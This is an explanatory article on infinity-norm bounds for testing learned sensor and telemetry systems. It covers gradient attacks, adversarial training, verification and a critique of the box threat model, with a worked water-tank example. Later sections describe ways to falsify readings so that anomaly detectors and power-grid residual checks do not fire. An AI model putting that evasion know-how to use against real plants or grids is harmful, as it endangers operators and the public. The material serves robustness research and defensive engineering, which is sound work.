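# Infinity-norm bounds as a threat model for sensor and telemetry data

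## Sensor data, normalisation and the infinity-norm bound

An infinity-norm bound is a rule for testing machine-learning systems against tampered data. It lets a simulated attacker change any or all of the input values, each by at most a fixed amount, ε. The rule became common in research on images, where a small enough change to every pixel is invisible. Researchers now also apply it to telemetry, which is measurements of itself or its surroundings that a system sends elsewhere for monitoring or control. A tank level, unlike a pixel value, has a meaningful unit, and it also depends on what flowed into the tank a minute ago. Whether the rule makes sense for such data is disputed.

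### Telemetry and learned systems

IEEE's *Telemetry* applies the term to the whole chain from the sensor through encoding and transmission to the final display. An attacker can try to falsify a reading at any point in that chain. At the receiving end there is often a learned system, meaning a detector, predictor or controller that engineers trained on data instead of writing by hand. It usually reads many channels, each of which is one measured quantity recorded over time.

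*PhaseNet++* (2026) describes a typical case, an anomaly detector that reads 51 sensor channels from SWaT, a six-stage water-treatment testbed in Singapore. The detector learns patterns from normal operation and gives each new stretch of readings a score that increases as the readings deviate from those patterns. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data. The SWaT recordings cover seven days of normal operation and four days in which experimenters launched 36 physical attacks.

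In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) test policies (learned functions that map sensor readings to motor commands) for simulated robots such as Hopper, which has a single leg. Hopper's policy takes eleven numbers as input at each step: the height and angle of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities.

Telemetry can also come from computers. A learned controller can use processor utilisation and queue lengths to decide how many copies of a cloud service to run. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, re-tested three learned controllers for computing services under several conditions, including an attack on the controller's input with ε = 0.05.

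The arithmetic is easier with a smaller, invented example. A water tank has a floor area of 50 m², a sensor reads its level once a minute, and an alarm goes off when the level reaches 4.5 m.

| Channel | Range | Standard deviation | Sensor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0 to 5 m | 0.4 m | 5 mm |
| Inflow | 0 to 100 m³/h | 8 m³/h | 0.5 m³/h |
| Pump | 0 (off) or 1 (on) | – | – |

The floor area determines how the first two channels are related. If nothing leaves the tank, an inflow of 60 m³/h adds one cubic metre and raises the level by 2 cm every minute.

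### Threat models and perturbations

A threat model describes what an attacker can change, what they know and what they want. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks in much the same way, by the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. It distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send it queries. White-box attacks rest on strong assumptions, but they are still worth studying, mainly because they test a system against the worst case (NIST, 2025).

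The bound ε belongs under capabilities. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this part of the threat model as a set of allowed perturbations. A perturbation δ is the difference between the reading the model receives, x′, and the reading x it would have received without interference:

δ = x′ − x

The perturbation initially changes only the sensor reading, not the physical state. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the policy chooses its action from the false reading, while the robot moves from its true position. Khilji and colleagues corrupt only the learned controller's input, so the conventional controller it competes against still receives the true state.

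### Four norms and one box

A norm turns the many entries of a perturbation into one number for its size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list L0, L2 and the infinity norm as the three in wide use, and *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) includes L1 as well. For p of 1 or more, the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

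As p grows, the largest entry swamps the others, and in the limit it is all that remains. That limit is the infinity norm. (L0 is a norm only by courtesy, since doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 unchanged.)

Suppose an attacker raises the tank's scaled level reading by 0.3, lowers its scaled inflow reading by 0.4, and leaves the pump reading unchanged, so that δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Size |
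|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | two of three | 2 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 | 0.7 |
| L2 | Straight-line distance | √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) | 0.5 |
| Infinity | Largest absolute change | max(0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 |

If the attacker changes all three values, with δ = (0.4, −0.4, 0.4), L0 rises to 3, L1 to 1.2 and L2 to about 0.69, but the infinity norm is still 0.4. Once one value has moved by 0.4, the others can move just as far without increasing the infinity norm.

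The set of all inputs within ε of the original therefore has a simple description:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

This set, called the infinity-norm ball, is a box. With two channels it is a square of side 2ε, and with three it is a cube. Each channel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, whereas under an L2 limit the channels share one allowance, so a large change to the level leaves less for the inflow. If all 51 SWaT channels move by 0.1 after scaling, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 0.71 but an infinity norm of 0.1, the same as if only one channel had moved by that amount.

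The same independence holds over time. An hour of tank data is 60 readings of three channels, or 180 values, and each has its own interval of ±ε. The level at 10:01 can go up by the full amount and the level at 10:02 down by the full amount. *GENADA* (2026), which concerns attacks on time-series classifiers, gives the operation that keeps an attack inside the box:

clip(x′) = min{max{x′, x − ε}, x + ε}

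Attack software applies the infinity-norm bound to each value separately. If the true scaled level is 0.60 and ε is 0.1, the software reduces a proposed reading of 0.75 to 0.70, regardless of the inflow.

### Scaling, and where ε applies

Raw sensor channels have different ranges. Inflow, for example, goes up to 100, while the pump channel goes up to 1. A network trained on raw values would tend to give the larger values too much weight, so engineers first rescale each channel, most often in one of three ways.

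Min–max scaling sends the lowest recorded value to 0 and the highest to 1:

u = (x − min) / (max − min)

Z-scoring subtracts the channel's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Two tank levels differ by 1 after min–max scaling if they are 5 m apart, and after z-scoring if they are 0.4 m apart. For both methods, engineers normally compute the constants from the training data and keep them fixed, so a live reading outside the recorded range can fall below 0 or above 1 on the min–max scale.

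Per-window z-scoring uses the same formula with a mean and standard deviation taken afresh from each window w, such as the last hour:

z = (x − μ_w) / σ_w

When each window is normalised by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, some changes to the raw signal never reach the model. If an attacker adds 30 cm to every level reading in the window, the mean rises by 30 cm too, so the subtraction cancels the shift and the model's input does not change. A window scaled this way always has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most points in an infinity-norm box around it do not, so no raw signal could produce them, and an "attack" at one of those points cannot be carried out by tampering with the signal. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports a problem of this kind for a classifier used in aligning accelerator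 equipment, where normalisation and padding restrict the possible inputs in ways that a plain infinity-norm ball does not capture.

Researchers nearly always state ε in scaled units. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) min–max scales all sensor readings and treats changes below 0.1 as imperceptible. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) also uses min–max scaling, with bounds from 0.01 to 0.50 of each feature's range in the training data. *CITADEL* (2026), on radio-jamming detection, sets its bound after z-scoring. The robot-control benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026) uses ε values between 0.05 and 0.15 on normalised observations. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), on network intrusion detection, takes logarithms before standardising, so a change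 of ε is closer to multiplying the original quantity than to adding to it. It also limits perturbations to features the attacker can modify.

The infinity-norm bound is usually applied to normalised data, but it can also be applied to raw data. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) does this in a task that involves balancing a simulated pole on a cart. The bound of 0.05 applies to the raw coordinates, although the network receives inputs scaled to between −1 and 1.

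The physical size of ε = 0.1 therefore depends on the scaling. For the tank's level, it is half a metre under min–max scaling and 4 cm under z-scoring.

### Attacking the box and defending it

The threat model defines which inputs are allowed, and an attack searches among them for one that makes the model fail. Both standard searches use the gradient. For each input value, the gradient gives the direction in which the model's error (its loss, L) rises fastest. Computing the gradient directly requires white-box access.

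Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value with a non-zero slope moves by the full ε and the attack moves the input to a corner of the box. That corner is the most damaging point in the box for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slope at the starting point.

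Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the move in smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result back into the box:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Testers often restart the procedure from random points in the box. An attacker who wants to evade an anomaly detector uses the same procedure to lower the anomaly score until it falls below the alarm threshold.

Adversarial training puts such attacks inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest over the model's parameters θ, with the expectation E taken over the training data:

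min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct answer. The attack searches for the worst δ, and training adjusts θ to reduce the loss at that δ. In Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiment on handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. But an attack only approximates the inner maximum, so Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training gives no guarantee.

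Certified robustness provides a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's answer, but not that the answer is correct. If a tank classifier wrongly labels a rising level as normal, that prediction can still have a valid certificate, and the classifier will then make the same mistake for every perturbed reading within the infinity-norm bound.

Both approaches estimate robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the threat model. PGD may overestimate it because attacks can miss failures, while proof methods may underestimate it because they can fail to certify safe inputs. If a classifier survives PGD on 60 of 100 test inputs and a proof method certifies its correct answers on 45, its true robust accuracy on that set is between 45% and 60%.

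### Three views of the bound

Researchers disagree about whether the box is the right set to search. Some consider it a sound test because a safety-critical model should not change its answer when every reading stays within a small distance of its true value, whether an attacker or ordinary sensor noise moved it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) motivates its proofs this way. Critics reply that the box includes combinations of readings that no plant or robot would produce and leaves out real attacks that move one channel a long way. Chen and colleagues object in particular to a single fixed bound for quantities with different physical meanings. Others want to replace the box with sets based on what an attacker can reach, what physics permits and what existing alarms would catch. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) starts with the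 physical limits, requiring altered readings to obey linear relations learned from the normal data of two water testbeds.

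## The case for bounding every reading by the same amount

The infinity norm entered this research through an argument about the limited precision of instruments. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is not rational for a classifier to treat two images differently if every pixel differs by less than that. Their limit on the change to each pixel, ε, was "small enough to be discarded by the sensor or data storage apparatus".

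An instrument rounds each reading separately, so the argument depends on the infinity norm's limit on each individual value. An L2 bound limits the combined change across all readings, so it describes rounding poorly.

After min–max scaling, the accuracy of the tank's level sensor (5 mm) is 0.001 and that of its inflow sensor (0.5 m³/h) is 0.005. A controller that starts a pump because the level reading rose by 3 mm is reacting to something the sensor cannot reliably measure. So far the argument carries over from images to tanks without trouble. But ε = 0.1 is 100 times the accuracy of the level sensor and 20 times that of the inflow sensor, so precision cannot justify a bound of that size. (Goodfellow and colleagues also used larger values, on digit images, for a different reason.)

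They expected the same answer on both inputs only "for problems with well-separated classes", and monitoring tasks often lack such classes. With the tank's alarm set at 4.5 m, levels of 4.499 m and 4.501 m are only 2 mm apart but require different answers, so even a perfect alarm changes its output inside a very small box when the water is near the threshold. A tester who counts every such change as a failure will penalise correct behaviour.

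### Noise that is unknown but bounded

Engineers described sensor errors with fixed limits long before anyone attacked a neural network. A data sheet typically gives a tolerance, such as ±5 mm, and often says little about how errors are distributed within it. Schweppe (1968) started from this situation in *Recursive state estimation*, assuming that errors are unknown except for bounds on their magnitude or energy. His method estimates a set of possible system states instead of a single best guess.

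Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 3.000 m, so the true level is between 2.995 and 3.005 m. For the next minute the inflow sensor reads 60 m³/h and nothing leaves the tank, so the level rises by 2 cm, give or take 0.2 mm, to between about 3.015 and 3.025 m. The next level reading is 3.023 m, which by itself puts the level between 3.018 and 3.028 m. Only levels between 3.018 and about 3.025 m fit both ranges, so the uncertainty has shrunk from 10 mm to about 7 mm. If the second reading had been 3.050 m, no level would fit both, and the engineer would know that a sensor was outside its tolerance or that the tank was gaining water some other way.

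Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) compared two ways of limiting the errors. One limits their total energy over the whole period, much like an L2 bound. The other limits them at each instant, which they called "the more practically important case". With several sensors, their limit at each instant is an ellipsoid rather than a box, but with a single sensor both are an interval. When Milanese and Vicino (1991) reviewed the field in *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty*, they saw the most recent progress in work that limits each component separately.

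This history gives the box a respectable precedent in engineering, but Schweppe's successors always combined the error bounds with a model of the system. In the tank example, it was the model that ruled out the impossible levels. Robustness tests for learned systems have usually applied the bounds without such a model.

### The worst case for a linear model

A second attraction of the box is that its worst case has a simple formula. Take a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation δ changes the model's output by

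w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

No term can exceed |wᵢ||δᵢ|, and inside the box no |δᵢ| can exceed ε. So

w·δ ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |wₙ||δₙ| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The attacker can reach this limit exactly by setting δᵢ = ε sign(wᵢ) for each reading, which makes every term wᵢδᵢ equal to ε|wᵢ|. The maximum of w·δ over the box is therefore ε‖w‖₁.

The L1 norm appears because it is the dual of the infinity norm. The dual of a norm measures how much a weight vector can gain from a perturbation of size 1. Each choice of bound has its own dual, and the choice matters a great deal. Here is the worst case for a model with 100 inputs, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, when ε is 0.1:

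| Bound on the perturbation | Worst shift in the output | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | ε × L1 norm of the weights | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| L2 | ε × L2 norm of the weights | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| L1 | ε × largest weight | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 |

The same number, 0.1, permits a hundred times as much damage under an infinity-norm bound as under an L1 bound.

The formula can also certify a linear classifier's decision. If the classifier compares its score to a threshold, and the score is more than ε‖w‖₁ away from that threshold, no change within the box can alter the decision. In the example, this holds for any input whose score is more than 0.5 away from the threshold.

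Random noise of the same size does far less. If each of the 100 inputs moves up or down by 0.1 at random, each term in the sum is +0.005 or −0.005, and most cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.005 × √100 = 0.05, a tenth of the worst case. Fewer than one random draw in a million would raise the output by even half the worst-case amount. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in practice when networks they had trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM inputs.

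Searching for the worst case is also useful in systems that nobody is attacking, because random testing can easily miss rare faults. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion. If a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, an unlucky combination of errors within the same limits probably will not either.

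The gap between worst-case and random noise widens as the number of inputs grows. With n inputs and weights of average size m, worst-case noise shifts the output by εmn, while noise with random signs shifts it by about εm√n. A window of 60 readings from SWaT's 51 channels contains 3,060 values. With weights of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the worst-case shift is 15.3, against about 0.28 for random signs. Training tends to produce smaller weights when there are more inputs, which slows the growth without necessarily stopping it. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, random noise has the same effect at every size, but the worst case still grows with √n.

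### The same sum in control theory

Control engineers had reached the same formula by a different route. In *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, Vidyasagar (1986) asked how to design a controller that minimises the largest excursion of the output when a disturbance never dies away and is arbitrary except for a known maximum amplitude. In *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, Pearson and Boyd (1987) distinguished the l1 norm of a discrete-time system, which gives its peak gain, from the H-infinity norm, which gives its root-mean-square gain. Peak gain is the relevant measure for a system such as a tank that must not overflow.

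The weights in this setting are the system's impulse response, g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on, which is the output that follows a single pulse of size 1. For inputs that never exceed ε, the largest possible output is

ε(|g(0)| + |g(1)| + |g(2)| + …)

*On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) gives methods for computing this sum when the impulse response is infinitely long. A set of Stanford lecture notes, *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008), proves the formula and constructs the worst input, which is ε times the sign of each entry in the time-reversed impulse response. This is the same as the linear-model attack, with time steps in place of input features.

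Suppose a controller estimates how fast the tank is filling by subtracting the previous level reading from the current one. Its impulse response is 1 followed by −1, and the absolute values add up to 2. Sensor errors of up to 5 mm can therefore make the estimate wrong by 10 mm a minute, which happens when one reading is 5 mm too low and the next is 5 mm too high. An inflow of 30 m³/h would raise the level at the same rate. A controller that averages the two readings has the response 0.5, 0.5, which adds up to 1, so its error never exceeds 5 mm. The worst sensor error for this controller is a constant offset. An engineer can use the impulse response to identify which pattern of sensor errors affects a controller most.

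Neural networks are not linear, which limits what the derivation can explain. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this by computing exactly how image classifiers behave along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The gradient would hardly change along that line if the networks were close to linear there, but it differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. FGSM and PGD remain effective attacks on such networks, but a tester cannot predict the damage to a deep network by adding up gradients and has to find the worst case by search or proof.

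### Searching the box and proving things about it

An infinity-norm bound is easy to enforce during an attack, because clipping each reading after a PGD step brings the input back within the bound. An L2 limit is almost as convenient, since the attack can shrink the whole perturbation by one factor. Physical constraints are harder to enforce. For example, if every change in a tank's level has to match the inflow to within the accuracy of the sensors, correcting one reading can force changes to its neighbours, and finding the nearest allowed point generally means solving an optimisation problem at every step of the attack.

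PGD also gives consistent results in practice, at least on images. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the box around individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that an attacker using only gradients would not find anything much worse. But PGD can still miss failures. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. A small network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten restarts, but an exhaustive search of the same box found a version that the network read as a two.

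Gowal and colleagues used interval arithmetic to get guarantees instead. The method starts with the box, which is an interval for each input, and computes an interval for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the output. For a unit with weights w and bias b, the centre of the new interval is the unit's ordinary output at the centres of the input intervals. The radius is the sum of the input radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. When all the input radii are ε, that sum is again ε‖w‖₁.

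An invented alarm network with one hidden layer is small enough to work through by hand. It has two hidden units, both with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The network adds the two results and sounds the alarm if the total exceeds 1.05. Suppose the scaled level is 0.6, the scaled inflow is 0.5 and ε is 0.1.

| Unit | Centre | Radius | Interval | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
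| 2 × level − inflow − 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| −level + inflow + 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The total lies between 0.2 and 1.1. Since 1.1 is above the alarm threshold, this calculation cannot rule out a false alarm.

The true total never exceeds 0.7 in the box. A high inflow raises the second unit but lowers the first, so the two cannot reach their maxima together. Interval arithmetic ignores this and overestimates the total. Cutting the box into pieces tightens the bound. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.9 for levels between 0.5 and 0.6, and 1.0 for levels between 0.6 and 0.7. Both are below 1.05, so no perturbation in the original box sets off the alarm.

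Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which is little enough to repeat at every training step. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network to keep its interval bounds small also makes those bounds fairly tight. On standard image datasets, networks trained this way achieved higher proved accuracy than networks trained with slower, more precise methods.

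### Verification in 2026

Current verification tools are more elaborate versions of the same two steps. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2026 verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026), propagates linear bounds, which keep track of some of the relations between units that plain intervals lose. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. Eleven teams entered the competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 report illustrates a single competition problem with an image classifier, one input image and a value of ε.

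The scoring shows how much defenders value a precisely defined set of permitted inputs. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted set, to allow for rounding in the software. They stopped in 2026 because this tolerance in effect enlarged the set, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it and both could count as right. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that, for defences in general, nobody can show that a claim of robustness is false without a stated threat model.

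The box may be popular partly because of the software. The first version of the competition's standard file format could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, such as a rule relating the change in level to the inflow. The version released in 2026 handles those and nonlinear operations too. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) also allows sets other than boxes. It describes an input set as a central point plus a weighted sum of directions, with linear constraints on the weights α. Requiring |αᵢ| ≤ ε for each weight gives an infinity-norm bound, and other constraints give other shapes. *NNV3* applies this method to networks that predict voltages in a power grid and reports the percentage of predictions it can verify as the allowed error in the grid data grows.

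A proof may still be of little use to an operator. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a paper on systems that decode neural recordings, warns that a certificate can correctly bound how far a model's output moves but be too loose to guarantee that the task succeeds. Perturbations in these systems can include sensor noise and the failure of a whole channel, and a dead channel's reading may differ from the true value by far more than any small ε.

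Verification also doesn't settle which ε to use. One response, recommended by *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), is to plot the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly as ε grows, instead of reporting a score at a single ε. The box of perturbations allowed at a smaller ε lies inside the box for a larger one, so the true curve can only stay level or fall. An operator who knows how accurate the sensors are can read the curve at the matching ε.

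### A fuel sensor with a proved error

The best example of the box used as its engineering defenders intend comes from car engines. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a virtual sensor, a model that estimates one quantity from measurements of others. It estimates how much fuel an injector delivered. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, all scaled to between 0 and 1. The network has only 32 hidden units because it must fit on an engine controller.

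Wong and colleagues based the size of the box on the noise they observed in the sensors. Each reading in the series could move by 1% of its range, and the reading from the second sensor by 0.1%. So the box has a different width for each instrument, and its largest width is a tenth of the ε = 0.1 that other tests use. The team trained one network normally, one on randomly perturbed data, and one to minimise a proved bound on its error. They then measured each network's mean relative error on 1,000 test points.

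| Training | No noise | Random noise in the box | PGD attack | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.6% | 8.8% | 43.9% | 45.6% |
| With random noise | 6.8% | 7.9% | 33.4% | 35.1% |
| Provably robust | 10.8% | 10.9% | 16.4% | 16.5% |

The top row supports the linear argument on real sensor data. Random noise added about two percentage points to the standard network's error, while worst-case noise of the same size added 37. PGD also came close to the exact worst case, which Wong and colleagues could compute because the network is small. Checking all the test points took 15 to 20 minutes.

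The benefit of the robust network depends on how often the noise is close to its worst case. With random noise it was less accurate than the standard network, with an error of 10.9% against 8.8%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) weighs such a trade by calculating how often attacks would have to occur before a defended model has the lower overall error. For one defended image classifier, they would have to occur at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation with the fuel sensor's figures gives about 13%, assuming each reading is either perfectly clean or has PGD-level noise. That seems high for noise that nobody controls, although a designer who fears one very large error more than many small ones may still accept the robust network.

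Wong and colleagues write that such a sensor may never face worst-case inputs in the real world, and they offer the proved limit as a specification, like the tolerance on an ordinary instrument. To lose less accuracy, they trained another network for robustness only in the upper 40% of the output range, because accuracy matters most for large injections. In that range its error on clean data was 3%, against 2.7% for the standard network, and its proved limit was 10.7% instead of 17.8%. Such a limit covers only boxes around the 1,000 test points, not operating conditions missing from the test data.

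### The floor argument

The arguments so far defend small boxes as descriptions of noise. For security, people who defend small boxes treat them as a minimum standard, so the boxes don't need to resemble real attacks. A real attacker is likely to be stronger than one confined to small changes, so a model that fails inside a small box will fail against the real attacker too.

In their guidance on testing defences, Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models based on norms are "highly limited" and that passing such a test does not imply robustness in more realistic settings. But they write that a defence that is not robust to bounded perturbations will "almost certainly" not be robust under more realistic threat models either. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers, likewise describes robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

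The logic is sound if the attacker can produce every input in the box. Call the box B and the set of inputs the attacker can produce A. If B lies entirely within A, any failure in B is also a failure in A, however much larger A may be. If part of B lies outside A, the failure that the test found may be in that part, and then it tells the operator nothing about this attacker. (Whether real sensor attacks leave parts of the box out of reach is the critics' main question.)

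The argument has simple counterexamples. In the earlier linear model with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.05, the box at ε = 0.1 allows a shift of 0.5, so the model fails the test if an input's score is 0.3 from the decision threshold. But an attacker who controls only five channels, and can report any value within their range of 1, can shift the score by at most 5 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.25. That is too little to change the decision, even though the attacker can change each of those five readings by up to ten times as much as the test allows. With ten channels, the shift could reach 0.5 and the model could fail.

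Whether a failed test is a concern depends on the attacker's access. The floor argument is strong for an intruder who controls the gateway through which all of a plant's readings pass, because that intruder can rewrite every one of them. The argument also assumes that the attacker can find the damaging combination. An intruder without white-box access to the model would have to search by trial and error or build a substitute model.

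This probably explains why the argument is more convincing for images. Someone who uploads a picture to a classifier chooses every pixel, so they can make any perturbation within the bound. But tampering with a single flow meter gives an attacker control of only one channel, so they can't cause a failure that depends on 50 others changing in step.

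## The case that the box misses real data manipulation

An intruder who controls a single flow meter can report any inflow from 0 to 100 m³/h, whatever the true value. An infinity-norm bound of 0.1 instead describes an attacker who can alter every channel, but none by more than a tenth of its range. Critics object that the box omits manipulations that occur and includes others that cannot.

Because the box omits some real manipulations, a model can pass the test and still be unsafe. The box also includes impossible inputs, so a model can fail the test without being in any danger, and engineers may then give up accuracy to repair a weakness that nobody can exploit. People who treat the box as a minimum standard can accept the omissions, but the impossible inputs undermine their argument.

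### Replay, drift, scaling, coordination and delay

Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) study false data from the devices that count pedestrians in Melbourne in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*. They give formulas for four kinds of manipulation, which they think cover those reported for industrial control and smart meters. A fifth kind comes from Bulusu's *SoK* (2025), a survey of faults and attacks in computer-controlled physical systems, which separates false values from timing changes such as delay and reordering. In the table, x(t) is the true reading at time t, and the errors are shares of each channel's range.

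| Manipulation | Reading the model receives | Example in the tank | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | x(t − τ) | An old level of 1.0 m, while the tank stands at 4.5 m | 0.70 |
| Ramp bias | x(t) + β · min(1, (t − t₀)/ρ) | The level reading drifts down by 0.1 m an hour | 0.10 after 5 hours, 0.40 after 20 |
| Scaling | γ · x(t) | Every level reading is 20% too low | 0.04 at 1 m, 0.18 at 4.5 m |
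| Coordinated change | x(t) + C · c(t) | Inflow reads 30 m³/h too low, and the level reading falls behind to match | Inflow 0.30; level 0.12 after an hour |
| Delay | x(t − d) | Readings arrive 10 minutes late while the level rises 2 cm a minute | 0.04 |

The size of a replay error depends on how much the plant has changed since the recording. If the old level is within half a metre of the present one, the replay fits inside a box with ε = 0.1. The replay in the table is outside even a box with ε = 0.4, and it silences the tank's 4.5 m alarm.

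In the ramp formula, β is the final error, t₀ is the start time and ρ is how long the ramp takes. The drift in the table adds less than 2 mm a minute, within the level sensor's accuracy of 5 mm, so no single step looks unusual. But the drift exceeds the ε = 0.1 box after five hours and the ε = 0.4 box after twenty.

Scaling by γ = 0.8 keeps the error within ε = 0.1 up to a true level of 2.5 m, but the error exceeds ε above that. A full tank would read 4.0 m, so the alarm would never go off.

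To make a coordinated change, an attacker invents a false state of the whole system, c, and the matrix C converts it into a change for each sensor. In the tank, an inflow reading that is 30 m³/h too low hides half a cubic metre of inflow a minute, which raises the level by 1 cm. If the level reading also falls behind by 1 cm a minute, the two readings agree, although both are wrong. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call this the dangerous kind because checking only for statistical irregularities cannot detect it.

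A delay has the same formula as a replay with a fixed lag, and every value that arrives is genuine. The level error in the table is small, but if the pump started within the last ten minutes, the pump channel still reads 0 instead of 1, which is outside any box with ε below 1.

Enlarging the box to ε = 0.7 would include the replay, but even at ε = 0.4 no tank alarm that reads only the level can always be right. At that size, a tank standing at 2.6 m could report anything from 0.6 to 4.6 m and the alarm should stay silent, while a tank standing at 4.6 m could report anything from 2.6 m upwards and the alarm should sound. A reading between 2.6 and 4.6 m could come from either tank, so the alarm would have to both sound and stay silent for the same reading. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar point about images in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, where they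 argue that a larger ε soon lets in pictures that look obviously different from the original.

Defenders' better reply is that small falsifications can also do harm. Bhattacharjee and Das report in *Building a Unified Data Falsification Threat Landscape for IoT/CPS Applications* that published methods rarely identify compromised smart meters when the readings are off by less than 450 watts. In their own work, classical statistical detection failed when the average falsification was smaller than the data's standard deviation, even though the harm to the utility was still significant. The tank's level and inflow each have a standard deviation of 0.08 of their range, so a constant falsification of that size would fit inside a box with ε = 0.1.

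However, a detector with a certificate at ε = 0.1 around normal data must classify all readings within half a metre of the true level as normal, which includes the first five hours of the drift. If the detector is meant to catch tampering, a larger certified box guarantees that it will miss this attack for longer.

### False data injection in power grids

Power-grid operators cannot measure everything they need to know, so their software estimates the state of the grid from meter readings. A residual detector then compares each reading with the value implied by the estimate, and a large difference suggests a bad meter. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) describes a class of attacks that passes this check, and a journal version (2011) gives a fuller account.

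In the simplified linear model they used, the readings x depend on the state s through a matrix H, plus measurement errors e:

x = Hs + e

The software computes its estimate as ŝ = Kx, where K is a matrix chosen so that KH is the identity. It raises an alarm if the length of the residual, x − Hŝ, exceeds a threshold. Now suppose the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any vector c. The new estimate is

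K(x + Hc) = ŝ + c

and the new residual is

(x + Hc) − H(ŝ + c) = x − Hŝ

The estimate has moved by c and the residual has not changed at all. Nothing in the algebra limits the size of c.

Suppose the tank has a second level sensor, and the two sensors read 3.00 m and 3.01 m. The estimate is their average, 3.005 m, and each reading is 5 mm away from it. If an attacker adds 1 m to one sensor, both readings end up about half a metre from the new average, and the alarm goes off. If the attacker adds 1 m to both, the estimate is wrong by a metre, but each reading is still 5 mm away from it, so the alarm stays off.

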